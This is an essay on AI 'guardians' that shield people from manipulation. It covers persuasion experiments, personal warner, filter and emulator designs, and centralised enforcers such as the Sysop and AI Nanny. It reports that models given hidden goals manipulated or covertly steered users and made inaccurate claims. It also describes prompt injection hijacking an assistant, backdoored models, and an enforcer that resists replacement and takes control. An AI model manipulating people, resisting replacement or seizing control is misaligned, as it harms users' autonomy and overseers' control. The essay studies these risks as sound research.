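# AI Guardians of the Human Mind: Protection from Manipulation and the Risk That the Protector Manipulates

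## The threat to human minds and the idea of an AI guardian

An AI guardian is an AI system meant to protect a person's beliefs and choices from manipulation. Spam filters and scam-call blockers already do a small part of this. The larger idea comes from writers who expect AI systems to become far better than people at changing minds, and who doubt that a person without help could then tell a good reason from a trick.

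In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2025) says he came to the idea partly through his great-aunt. Her voicemail was full every time he called, and her daughter told him this was deliberate. There were so many phone scams that the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle her own calls, so she screened everything through her daughter. Branwen then asked himself why he expected to do any better in a few years. He already had trouble spotting simple machine-written text, and he had given up on large parts of social media as a source of information.

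In this household, the daughter is the guardian and the great-aunt is the protected person, sometimes called the "principal" or "user". Anyone on the other end of the phone line is a persuader, meaning any person or AI system that tries to change the protected person's mind, fairly or unfairly. The great-nephew was therefore a persuader too, and the screening kept him out along with the swindlers.

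### Where manipulation begins

A working definition of manipulation is influence that changes beliefs or choices by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. A caller who pretends to be from the tax office and demands that a fine be paid today in gift cards is clearly manipulating, since the central claim is false and the caller relies on fear and hurry instead of reasons. A daughter who tells her mother that tax offices do not take gift cards, and shows her the official notice, is clearly not manipulating her, because her mother can read the notice and disagree.

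A chatbot that offers forty true and relevant facts in ten minutes is harder to classify as persuading or manipulating. The listener could check any one of the facts, but not all of them in that time, and she may be persuaded by how many there are rather than by what they show. Whether the chatbot has exploited her reasoning depends on which of these persuaded her, and she may not know.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, draws the line in much the same place. Building on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024), it treats manipulation as persuasion that circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason, which it may do by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper also distinguishes two harms. Process harm lies in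 the attempt itself, which fails to respect the target's deliberation even if it doesn't change her mind. Outcome harm follows only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against her interests. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A guardian has to step in earlier, so it must judge mainly by the process.

### What experiments have measured

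Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which paid participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and then rate it again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports on such conversations with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's assigned side compared with a control group. For a model with every setting chosen to be as persuasive as possible, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking with GPT-4o, one of the models, participants still showed 36 to 42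 percent of the original effect.

The "levers" of the title are the things that made a model more or less persuasive. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were similar in size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. Instructing a model to argue with facts and evidence helped more than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. A small open model gained about three points when a second model picked the most promising of a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need the largest system. Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. In the most persuasive settings, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

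Much the same team, based largely at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then tested AI against professional persuaders and competitive debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

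| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21p, compared with just under 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

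All these figures count any change of mind, whether the persuasion was fair or manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation separately, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics; in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. *Efficacy* is how much more often participants who talked with Gemini changed their belief, or committed to an action or payment, than the card readers did. *Propensity* is the share of the model's replies containing at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or invented urgency. A second language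 model counted these cues, in the policy conversations only.

Propensity was 30.3 percent with the manipulative instructions and 8.8 percent without them. But the model that used more tricks often did not change more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging outsiders and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and the efficacy measure cannot distinguish people who yielded to a trick from people persuaded by a good argument. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone designing a guardian, because the number of tricks in a message is a poor guide to its effect.

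A model's record of manipulation in one setting may also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, from negotiation to office-style workflows. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. A model can also influence people without a plan to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that people's opinions shifted in spoken conversations even when the model had no instruction to persuade.

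### Why people may need help

The fear goes well beyond shifts of ten points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites two industry leaders who have expressed it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive machines would overwhelm many people, perhaps including him. They have in mind something close to reliable control, where a system can bring a chosen person to a chosen belief. No experiment has shown this kind of control. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

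People could still need protection from influence weaker than control, if their own scrutiny fails often enough. The AI's speed and volume give some reason to think it does. In the contest with experts, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second and made some 37 checkable claims per conversation. Participants had little sense of which claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt as well informed after false claims as after true ones.

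In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and came away with more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. A later correction undid the damage, which is encouraging for any guardian that can supply one.

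People also seem less guarded with machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Participants who thought they were debating an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in contesting it.

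Personalisation is a weaker reason for concern than many people assume. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. The models had each person's stated attitude, a short written reflection and, in some versions, nine demographic and political facts. A persuader that had read years of someone's messages would have far more information, but we can only guess how much that would help.

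People and AI also differ in their ability to persuade. Among 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found none that beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. Being bad at persuading doesn't necessarily make someone easy to persuade, but *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* links the two with a mathematical proof. Finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, while adopting a message that somebody else has found is comparatively easy. A persuader with more computing power can therefore search for arguments the listener would never have come up with, and the listener only has to hear one. The proof also implies that the search is hard for machines.

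Outside help may make people less vulnerable to manipulation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a paper on AI avatars, cites earlier research which found that people detect few manipulative turns in a conversation but are less likely to comply if warned at the right moment.

### The case against superhuman persuasion

The experts' contest itself gives the best reason for doubt. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words and a 90-second wait before each, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage apparently came only from saying more and saying it faster, which works only on people who sit and read. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accordingly says the difficult part is attention rather than persuasiveness.

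Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this under roughly ordinary conditions. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it, first for four weeks without interference. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

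Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the argument because the subject did not come up, even after the researchers added features to the platform to encourage it. This only partly explains the small effect, because the estimate was still just 0.068 among those who received the argument because of the secret instructions. Users also rated the stealth chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

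AI's persuasive power may also have a ceiling. Bocconi University, summarising an earlier study, reports that a tenfold increase in model size might add less than one percentage point of persuasive power. People who think superhuman persuasion is possible answer that cult leaders and gifted salespeople already win extraordinary agreement from some listeners, and that a system that could choose among all their methods would outdo any one of them. This is a fair argument about what is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has built such a system.

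The doubt is strongest against the claim that a company could quietly steer a nation's politics through ordinary chatbot use, though Velez and colleagues point out that their instructions were restrained and that they did not train the model to persuade. The doubt is much weaker against a persuader who already has someone's attention or who needs to succeed only rarely. Gwern's great-aunt, for example, had no reason to worry about average shifts in opinion. A swindler who calls ten thousand numbers can make a good living from a handful of victims, and cheap, fluent AI lets him call many more.

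### Two proposals and what they leave open

One proposal is to give each person their own AI guardian. In Gwern's version, a language model learns to emulate its user's personality, values and preferences, and screens all incoming messages for attacks, including fake media that appear to confirm one another. It would serve only that user's interests, whereas ordinary chatbots, he argues, serve those of the companies that own them, which earn money from advertising and subscriptions. He presents the guardian as one layer of defence for individuals and does not expect it to solve the wider problem of making AI systems safe.

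The other proposal gives the task to a single trusted system that protects everyone. Such a central enforcer could act against the manipulators themselves, for example by shutting down a scam operation. A personal guardian can block the operation's calls to one household, but the operation then tries the next number. The enforcer would also protect people who would never buy or set up a personal guardian. But everyone would depend on one system's judgement and continued honesty.

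Either way, someone has to show that a guardian can work when the persuader may be the more capable system and its most effective messages may contain few visible tricks. Even a guardian that works would raise other problems. Whoever decides which messages arrive also influences what the recipient believes, so filtering may itself be a way of shaping beliefs. A system that understands how minds change and has a person's trust is also well placed to manipulate that person, which raises the question of who checks the guardian. Years of dependence may also leave people less able to deal with manipulation themselves. The great-aunt had stopped dealing with callers altogether, and if her daughter were ever away, she would have to face them out of practice.

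## A personal guardian for each person

A personal guardian is loyal only to the one person it protects. Gwern's great-aunt has a human guardian, her daughter, who could protect her in three ways. She could sit by the phone and speak up when a call sounds wrong, leaving her mother to decide. She could answer the phone herself and pass on only the callers she trusts. Or she could deal with callers in her mother's place and say what her mother would have said. Proposals for AI guardians fall into the same three types. A warner comments, a filter decides which messages get through, and an emulator acts as the protected person would.

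A common fraud shows the differences. LTN, a Taiwanese news outlet, reported a minister's warning about criminals who take over accounts on LINE, a messaging app. One victim had been chatting with a familiar account for some time when the other party asked for money. The victim sent it and only then learned that a stranger had long been running the account.

Suppose a woman gets a message from her nephew's account saying that he has lost his wallet abroad, needs $2,000 tonight, and would rather she didn't tell his mother. The account is real, the message contains no suspicious link, and the story is plausible.

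### Warning before a mistake

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note on tools that could help people make better decisions, describes a "guardian angel" that works across a person's email, chat, documents and phone. It stays quiet until she is about to do something she may regret.

The guardian first gathers context from her recent typing and chats, her calendar, her earlier commitments, and the people she is writing to and how she knows them. It keeps this information on her own device where possible. In the nephew's case, it might have a record that he has never asked her for money, or that he wrote yesterday about an exam at home.

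Classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into types, then check whether what she is about to do resembles a common financial, legal or ethical mistake, or puts her privacy or reputation at risk. Other classifiers look for signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness, hurry or agitation, in which she may not be fit to decide. A first payment of $2,000, entered late at night minutes after an alarming message, should set off both kinds.

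The guardian's response depends on how serious the problem looks. It may do nothing, show a small visual cue that she can expand, ask a gentle question, or give an explicit warning with its reasons. If she has agreed, it may also alert someone she trusts. It also offers easy alternatives, such as waiting or getting a second opinion. Here the obvious one is to phone the nephew, as the Taiwanese minister advised. She can still send the money if she wants to.

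Most of Forethought's examples concern people's own lapses. One suggested first product would detect an angry email and propose a calmer version or a cooling-off period. The design also suits fraud, because a swindler eventually needs the victim to act. The guardian doesn't have to identify who is writing from the nephew's account if it can detect that a hurried person is about to make an unusual payment. It would help much less against manipulation that aims only to change a belief. Someone who gradually comes to distrust her daughter may never do anything that the guardian would flag as risky.

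Forethought wants the guardian to aim for endorsement, meaning the person's later approval on reflection, instead of what she wants in the moment. The same note sketches a system for recommending things to read and watch, which suggests how software might learn what people endorse. The system would ask for ratings a few days later, occasionally hold a longer interview, and check several kinds of data against one another so that it could not do well by exploiting just one. Forethought concedes that people may be poor judges of what was good for them. A guardian might also influence the approval it is aiming for.

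The note calls closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels". A fallen angel could use nearly the same components. Software that can detect when a woman is tired, and which question makes her hesitate, could use that information to sell her something. Software that blocked her payment until her daughter approved it would protect her from the false nephew by taking the decision away from her.

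Forethought considers no part of the guardian clearly infeasible, but expects that it would take a major software project to build and might be expensive to run. People would also tolerate it only if it were very reliable. If a person received fifty messages a day and the guardian wrongly flagged one in a hundred, she would get a false alarm every other day on average, and she might soon stop reading the alarms.

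Simple warning systems already run on phones. Google's Scam Detection analyses phone conversations for speech patterns common in fraud and alerts the user during the call. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes how Majik B., a Californian IT professional, took a call that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address. When the warning appeared, he hung up, checked his banking app and found no fraudulent charge. His experience is consistent with the finding, cited in *Whale You Go Green?*, that a well-timed warning makes people less likely to do what a manipulator wants. But companies choose which success stories to publish, and Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* says that the feature misses some scams and is "not 100% accurate".

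Scam Detection never runs on calls with the user's contacts. This protects her privacy, but it also leaves her exposed to anyone who can fake her nephew's number and voice. Google introduced a separate check for such calls in June 2026. When her nephew calls, his phone silently sends an encrypted confirmation. According to PhoneArena's *Google's June Android Drop is here*, if the confirmation is missing, her phone contacts his, and if his phone is not making a call, she gets a warning to hang up. The check doesn't depend on what the caller says, so even a perfect imitation of the nephew's voice would not get past it. It is on by default, but according to Android Authority's *Google's got an easy new way to keep you safe* (2026), it works only if both people use Google's Phone, Messages and Contacts apps. It also does not protect her from a written plea sent from the nephew's real account.

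### Filtering what arrives

A warner leaves the plea on the screen, where the woman can read it again and worry. A filter could hold it back.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a guardian that could do this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one version, kills everyone. Buterin objected that the scenario lets the leading AI become far more capable while everybody else's defences barely improve. To defend against superhuman persuasion, he recommended a less uniform flow of information and, for each person, an AI that runs on that person's own hardware and is explicitly loyal to them. Each person would then have the help of an analyser only slightly less capable than the persuader. It is still unclear whether that would be good enough.

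Buterin leaves open how much the analyser should hide. In his examples it checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours, which a tool that only warns could do too. He also wants it to counter "dark patterns", the design tricks that push people into purchases or subscriptions they didn't want, and software on users' side could remove these before they saw the page. He would like many groups to maintain open-source scam detectors based on different values, so that people could choose whose judgement to rely on.

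An earlier proposal, posted on an internet forum in 2022, would put a wrapper around the feeds people already use. The guardian would reorder videos or posts to suit the viewer's long-term goals rather than to keep her on the platform. She could get mathematics lectures from YouTube without drifting into popular science, or enjoy twenty minutes of TikTok and then stop. One programmer built a rough version for YouTube, which mapped videos by the recommendations linking them and let viewers pick a region of the map. Wrappers would learn faster if users shared their labels, since people often agree on what is clickbait. But a political group could then organise its members to label all their opponents' posts as clickbait. Forethought, which sketches a similar system, expects platforms funded by advertising to resist it.

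Buterin's example of a working pilot is Message Checker, a free app that Gogolook launched in Taiwan in October 2023. As mashdigi's *Gogolook launches a new anti-fraud app* explains, the app gathers notifications from LINE, Facebook, text messages and other services in one place. It checks the contents of these notifications against databases of dangerous web domains, rumours that fact-checkers have examined, and suspicious cryptocurrency wallets. The user can also choose keywords, and the app hides any notification that lacks them.

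These checks work best on scams that leave a known trace. The plea would probably pass, because a plainly worded request for a bank transfer contains little for the databases to match. A strict keyword filter might block it, but would block a real nephew's request just as easily.

Android took a clearer step from warning to filtering in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, reports that Google has arranged with several banks to check whether a call really comes from them. If a caller claiming to represent a participating bank fails the check, the phone ends the call and then tells the user. Blocking is easier to justify here than in the nephew's case, because the bank knows for certain whether it placed the call, and nobody keeps a similar record of the nephew's messages. A cautious filter could hold his message, try to reach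 him another way, and deliver the message along with the result. If he really is stranded with a dead phone, the delay may leave him at the airport overnight.

A guardian can also control outgoing messages and payments. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin describes software he wrote for himself that lets a language model read his email and chat messages and write to him, but requires his confirmation before the model writes to anyone else. He mainly fears that text in an incoming message will hijack the model and make it send scams to his contacts. When he tested the system with a scam email, the model refused to send it the first time and warned him to reconsider the second time. He would treat payments the same way, perhaps allowing up to $100 a day without confirmation.

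Buterin wants risky actions to require agreement from both the person and the model, and he would let the person overrule the model only after a delay or some extra effort. The benefit depends on how their mistakes are related. If each is fooled by 10 percent of scams and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of scams get through. If the same scams fool both, 10 percent still get through and the second check adds no protection. Buterin hopes that people and models fail in different ways, but even if they do, a person who habitually approves whatever the model approves will lose the benefit. The rule also blocks more honest payments, since either party can stop one.

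### Acting as the person would

Besides screening, Gwern's proposed guardian would write and plan for its owner and run other AI agents. He starts from two weaknesses in ordinary chatbots. A chatbot may follow instructions in any text it processes, so a stranger can attack it by, for example, putting instructions in an email, which is known as prompt injection. Its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) also stay fixed after training, so correcting it does not stop the same attack from working again.

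Gwern would begin with a language model chosen for its variety, without the standard assistant personality. He would train it on one person's emails, chat logs and other records until it could predict what she would write. He would keep training it as new text came in, a technique called dynamic evaluation, and mix in a little older material so that it kept its other skills. When the model was unsure what she would want, it would ask her and then train on the answer. It could measure its uncertainty by running several separately trained versions of itself and checking where their predictions differed.

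The theory behind this is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person knows what counts as a good result and the AI has to find out, partly by asking. The person can supply the right answer after each mistake, so the AI can learn quickly. Gwern points to DAgger, an imitation learning method with mathematical limits on *regret*, which is roughly how much worse the learner does over time than the best imitator its model could represent. He expects the questions to dwindle to a few hard ones a day. But limits of this kind apply to performance over many decisions, so they don't rule out a single disastrous one. A guardian could handle ten thousand messages well, then send its owner's savings to a swindler, and still have an excellent average.

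Gwern speculates that an emulator, a model trained to be a particular person, would be harder to hijack because it would have a settled identity. A person who opens an email ordering her to forward all her passwords sees a strange email and doesn't feel bound to obey it. Gwern suggests that an emulator would likewise read the attack as data, not as a command. He has not tested this.

Even if he is right, the nephew's plea is a false story that contains no command to the model. A faithful copy of a soft-hearted aunt might be as ready to pay as she is. Gwern would reply that the emulator should do what she would do, only better, for example by making checks she lacks the patience for. It could compare the plea with years of the nephew's messages, write back in her style with a question only he could answer, and consult her only if doubt remained. It would then protect her by being less like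 her, and someone would have to decide which of her weaknesses to leave out of the copy.

Gwern lays down three principles. The guardian must enhance its owner, not replace her for someone else's benefit. It must respect her mental sovereignty, so that no company can use its rules or terms of service to steer her through her guardian. It must also help her self-actualise, which means developing her ideals and personality rather than settling for her current ones.

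Sovereignty and self-actualisation can conflict when a person wants incompatible things. A gambler may want better odds and also want to quit. His guardian would treat the gambling as part of who he is by finding him better odds, or as a fault by helping him quit. Gwern would have the guardian ask him, but the gambler may answer differently before a race than after it.

Gwern acknowledges other limits. He rates the idea as only "possible" and accepts that an emulator could not oversee millions of superintelligent systems. Its values might also drift, though he would be satisfied if they drifted too slowly to matter much within a human lifetime. He knows of no existing product that comes close to his design. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million replies from chat logs. Few people have written that much.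 Gwern hopes that well-chosen questions can make up for having less text, but success with his own archive would not show that they can. Outsiders also could not easily check the results, since only the owner can tell whether the guardian has said what she would have said.

### Where the guardian runs

A guardian of any of these kinds needs access to someone's private messages, so it matters whose computer it runs on. Buterin wants it to run at home because he objects to giving a company a record of one's entire life, which the company could later use or sell. His own model, with about 35 billion parameters (adjustable weights), runs on a laptop with a high-end graphics card and produces about 90 tokens, or word fragments, per second. A model with 122 billion parameters would not fit on that laptop, and on two machines with more memory it produced only about 20 tokens per second, which he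 finds too slow to be worthwhile.

Gwern calls local models a "particularly dangerous" temptation. He thinks enthusiasts start from a love of running their own models and then look for reasons to do it. Most people don't want to maintain a server and never will. Home computers are also exposed to thieves, relatives and power cuts, and household electricity is limited. He doesn't trust the ordinary cloud either, because under the third-party doctrine in American law, people lose much of their constitutional privacy protection for information they hand to a company. He therefore expects guardians to run on sealed cloud servers.

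A sealed server relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the hardware designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing the data inside. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The user's device checks the signature and sets up an encrypted connection before sending any messages. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford group's prototype for private chat with a cloud model. The group had to protect the main processor, the graphics processor and all the traffic between them, and found no ready-made code that did all of this.

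The two men's views are closer than they sound, since both reject the ordinary cloud and see a use for sealed servers. Buterin warns that attackers break such hardware "all the time", but he agrees that it leaks far less than an ordinary server. He also admits that local AI is far from powerful enough for much of what he cares about, and that he once gave up on a hard programming task and handed it to Claude, Anthropic's cloud model. In his preferred arrangement, a local model would decide when to consult a stronger model elsewhere, and would remove private details from the question before sending it.

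People still disagree about how much intelligence the job requires. Buterin lists transcription, summarising and translation among the tasks that a laptop, or even a phone, already does well. Spotting a familiar scam may be another, and Google analyses calls entirely on the phone. But Pogorelec reports that Google's new optional protection against suspicious conversations with unknown senders uses larger models in a sealed cloud, which Google says even its own staff cannot look into. This suggests that the phone alone was not enough for the harder cases. The nephew's plea is one of these. Judging it depends more on knowing the family than on knowing about scams, so removing private details before asking for help would remove much of the evidence.

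Home systems and hosted services each have a weak point. A home system may have a hidden fault, since the developers of most freely downloadable models publish the weights but not the training data. Buterin worries about backdoors that make a model serve its creator when triggered. A hosted service gives attackers one large target, and shutting it down would leave all its customers unprotected at once.

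### Who could afford one, and who would use it

Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, because he thinks it is a mistake to economise on something so important. Part of the cost comes from continual training. Adjusting the weights after reading a text takes about twice as much computation as reading it, so a model that learns from everything it reads costs at least three times as much to run as one that doesn't. Running several versions to measure uncertainty multiplies the cost again, although a personalised model might be smaller to begin with.

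He expects prices to fall quickly and cites an estimate that AI algorithms became about three times more efficient each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a service that costs $1,000 a month today would cost about $37 in three years. But that would be the price of today's level of performance. If persuaders improve over the same three years, some of the savings will have to be spent on keeping up with them.

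In the meantime, Gwern would sell to chief executives, researchers and other heavy users, then release cheaper versions. Buterin would also start with a minority, but would choose politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies, because their decisions affect everyone and there may not be time to equip the whole public. For people who can't afford a powerful laptop, he suggests that a group of friends buy one and connect to it remotely. None of this does much for the great-aunt, who is more likely to need protection from swindlers than help with productivity.

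Lack of interest and trust may be bigger obstacles than price. Forethought expects that many people won't care enough to look for a guardian, and that nobody will use one without a great deal of trust. It also says that some of the people with most to gain from a related tool, an AI coach for self-reflection, may be the least likely to adopt it. The same could easily be true of guardians, since people who are sure that no one can fool them see no reason to install one. Forethought recommends starting with organisations that fear expensive mistakes, in fields such as finance and law, and building guardians into software that people already use. It also thinks "catching silly mistakes" would be easier to sell than improving people's judgement.

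Taiwan shows what kinds of guardian ordinary people will accept. Gogolook's *Whoscall wins Best App of 2025 on Google Play* reports that one in two people there use Whoscall, the company's app for identifying callers. Message Checker, which reads far more of a person's correspondence, had about 1.1 million installs, according to *Message Checker*, its page on the app-tracking site AppGoblin. The police have also released a scam-alert app with the security company Trend Micro, as TVBS News' *Taiwan launches AI app to combat sophisticated scams* (2025) reports. GASA, an anti-scam alliance, notes in its 2026 report on Taiwan that people also ask ChatGPT and Gemini about suspicious content. A general chatbot can thus serve as a free guardian, but only for someone already suspicious enough to ask.

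Phone makers can reach everyone else through default settings. Google turns on scam warnings for chat messages by default, but users have to turn on the warnings for calls themselves. Most people will probably get their first guardian this way, from a company with its own interests rather than from a developer who promises loyalty to them alone. Relatives may set up others. Trend Micro sells a family plan for its ScamCheck app that covers up to five people and sends an alert when one of them encounters a scam. If the great-aunt's daughter bought it, the great-aunt could start answering the phone again, and her daughter would get an alert when something went wrong.

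## One trusted system that protects everyone

When a stranger takes over a man's messaging account and asks his aunt for money, her personal guardian sees only one plausible request. A system that watched the whole messaging service would see a login from an unfamiliar phone, then the same request going out to forty relatives and friends. It could close the account, stop the payments and start tracing the stranger before the aunt finished reading the message.

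Such a central enforcer would need a rule defining manipulation to determine whom to stop. It would need to see how people influence one another, often in private. It would also need power over violators, for example to delete messages, freeze accounts or shut down other AIs. Finally, it would have to resist replacement, because anyone who could swap it for a more compliant system would control everyone's protection.

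A system with all of this would be something like a government. The best-known designs for such a system date from the early 2000s, and their designers were worried about dangers other than manipulation.

### The Sysop

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the safety of advanced AI, described what he called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. In this scenario, a superhuman AI that is reliably well disposed towards people becomes the operating system of the Solar System. A computer's operating system lets programs run freely except for operations it forbids. Under the Sysop, people could likewise do anything with the matter they owned, but someone who tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at your house would get the equivalent of an error message.

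Yudkowsky was arguing against a future of many separate communities, each run by its own AI. He compared the arrival of these AIs to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Suppose each new AI has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are peaceful is about 37 percent for a hundred AIs (0.99^100) and below 1 percent for five hundred. It keeps falling toward zero as more AIs arrive, unless the risk from each new one shrinks quickly enough.

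He also feared the opposite case, in which every community has perfect defences. A ruler could then torture the people inside a sealed community, and nobody outside could reach them. A Sysop running underneath every community would prevent both outcomes.

Yudkowsky supported the Sysop only as a solution to these two problems, so his reason for it would be gone if someone showed that neither would arise or that a Sysop would not solve them. He wanted the AI itself to settle the question, and he accepted that "no one entity can be trusted with power" might turn out to be true, which would count against the whole scheme.

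By December 2008, his picture had become gentler. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background like the laws of nature, and vanishes when nobody needs it. He wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he ruled out programming this picture into an AI, because it was only one man's preference. He thought the AI should take its values from whatever humanity as a whole would most coherently support after reflection.

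The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that a preference for such a procedure is still somebody's preference. He wrote that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it, although both act on their own values.

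That answer works for pies because people can agree on how to measure them. A missionary, an advertiser and a trade-union organiser would disagree about what counts as manipulation, and any procedure that settled on one definition would forbid something that one of them sincerely considers honest.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited machine than Yudkowsky's self-improving, reliably friendly AI, which he thought nobody knew how to build. His Nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge force of robots, and choose the actions it calculated would best serve an explicit list of goals.

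Several of these goals are restraints. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misreading its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Its remaining goals would be to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods, and to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job.

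The name is deliberate, since a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. Goertzel wanted time for humanity to prepare for the Singularity, a transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than people. He rested the case on five premises:

1. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
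3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology and head off disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth is a value judgement and the others are predictions. Goertzel was less sure of the fifth than the list suggests. A year later, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) discussed a Nanny that might delay the Singularity or prevent it for ever.

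Goertzel told people who feared that the Nanny would make itself a dictator that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and is not a law of intelligent systems. When others asked whether its builders might add a secret override, he said they would have reason not to, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. He added that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk further. He conceded that installing a Nanny would require either more cooperation between governments than existed or one party acting without asking the rest. He replied only "Oops" when a critic asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny was switched on, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

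Goertzel's answer about dictatorship deals with a Nanny that turns greedy, but it does much less to rule out one that faithfully pursues a badly written goal. He called that a tough problem with no perfect solution, and admitted that the Nanny might even misread the instruction to stay open to the possibility that it has misread its instructions.

### What changes when the danger is manipulation

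Goertzel presented the Nanny as protection against AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Several parts of the design work less well against manipulation.

Dangerous technology usually leaves physical traces. A laboratory needs equipment, materials and trained staff, which inspectors can look for. Manipulation needs only a conversation, and the same sentence may exploit one listener's reasoning and inform another's, so an enforcer would have to judge how the listener was thinking as well as what the speaker said.

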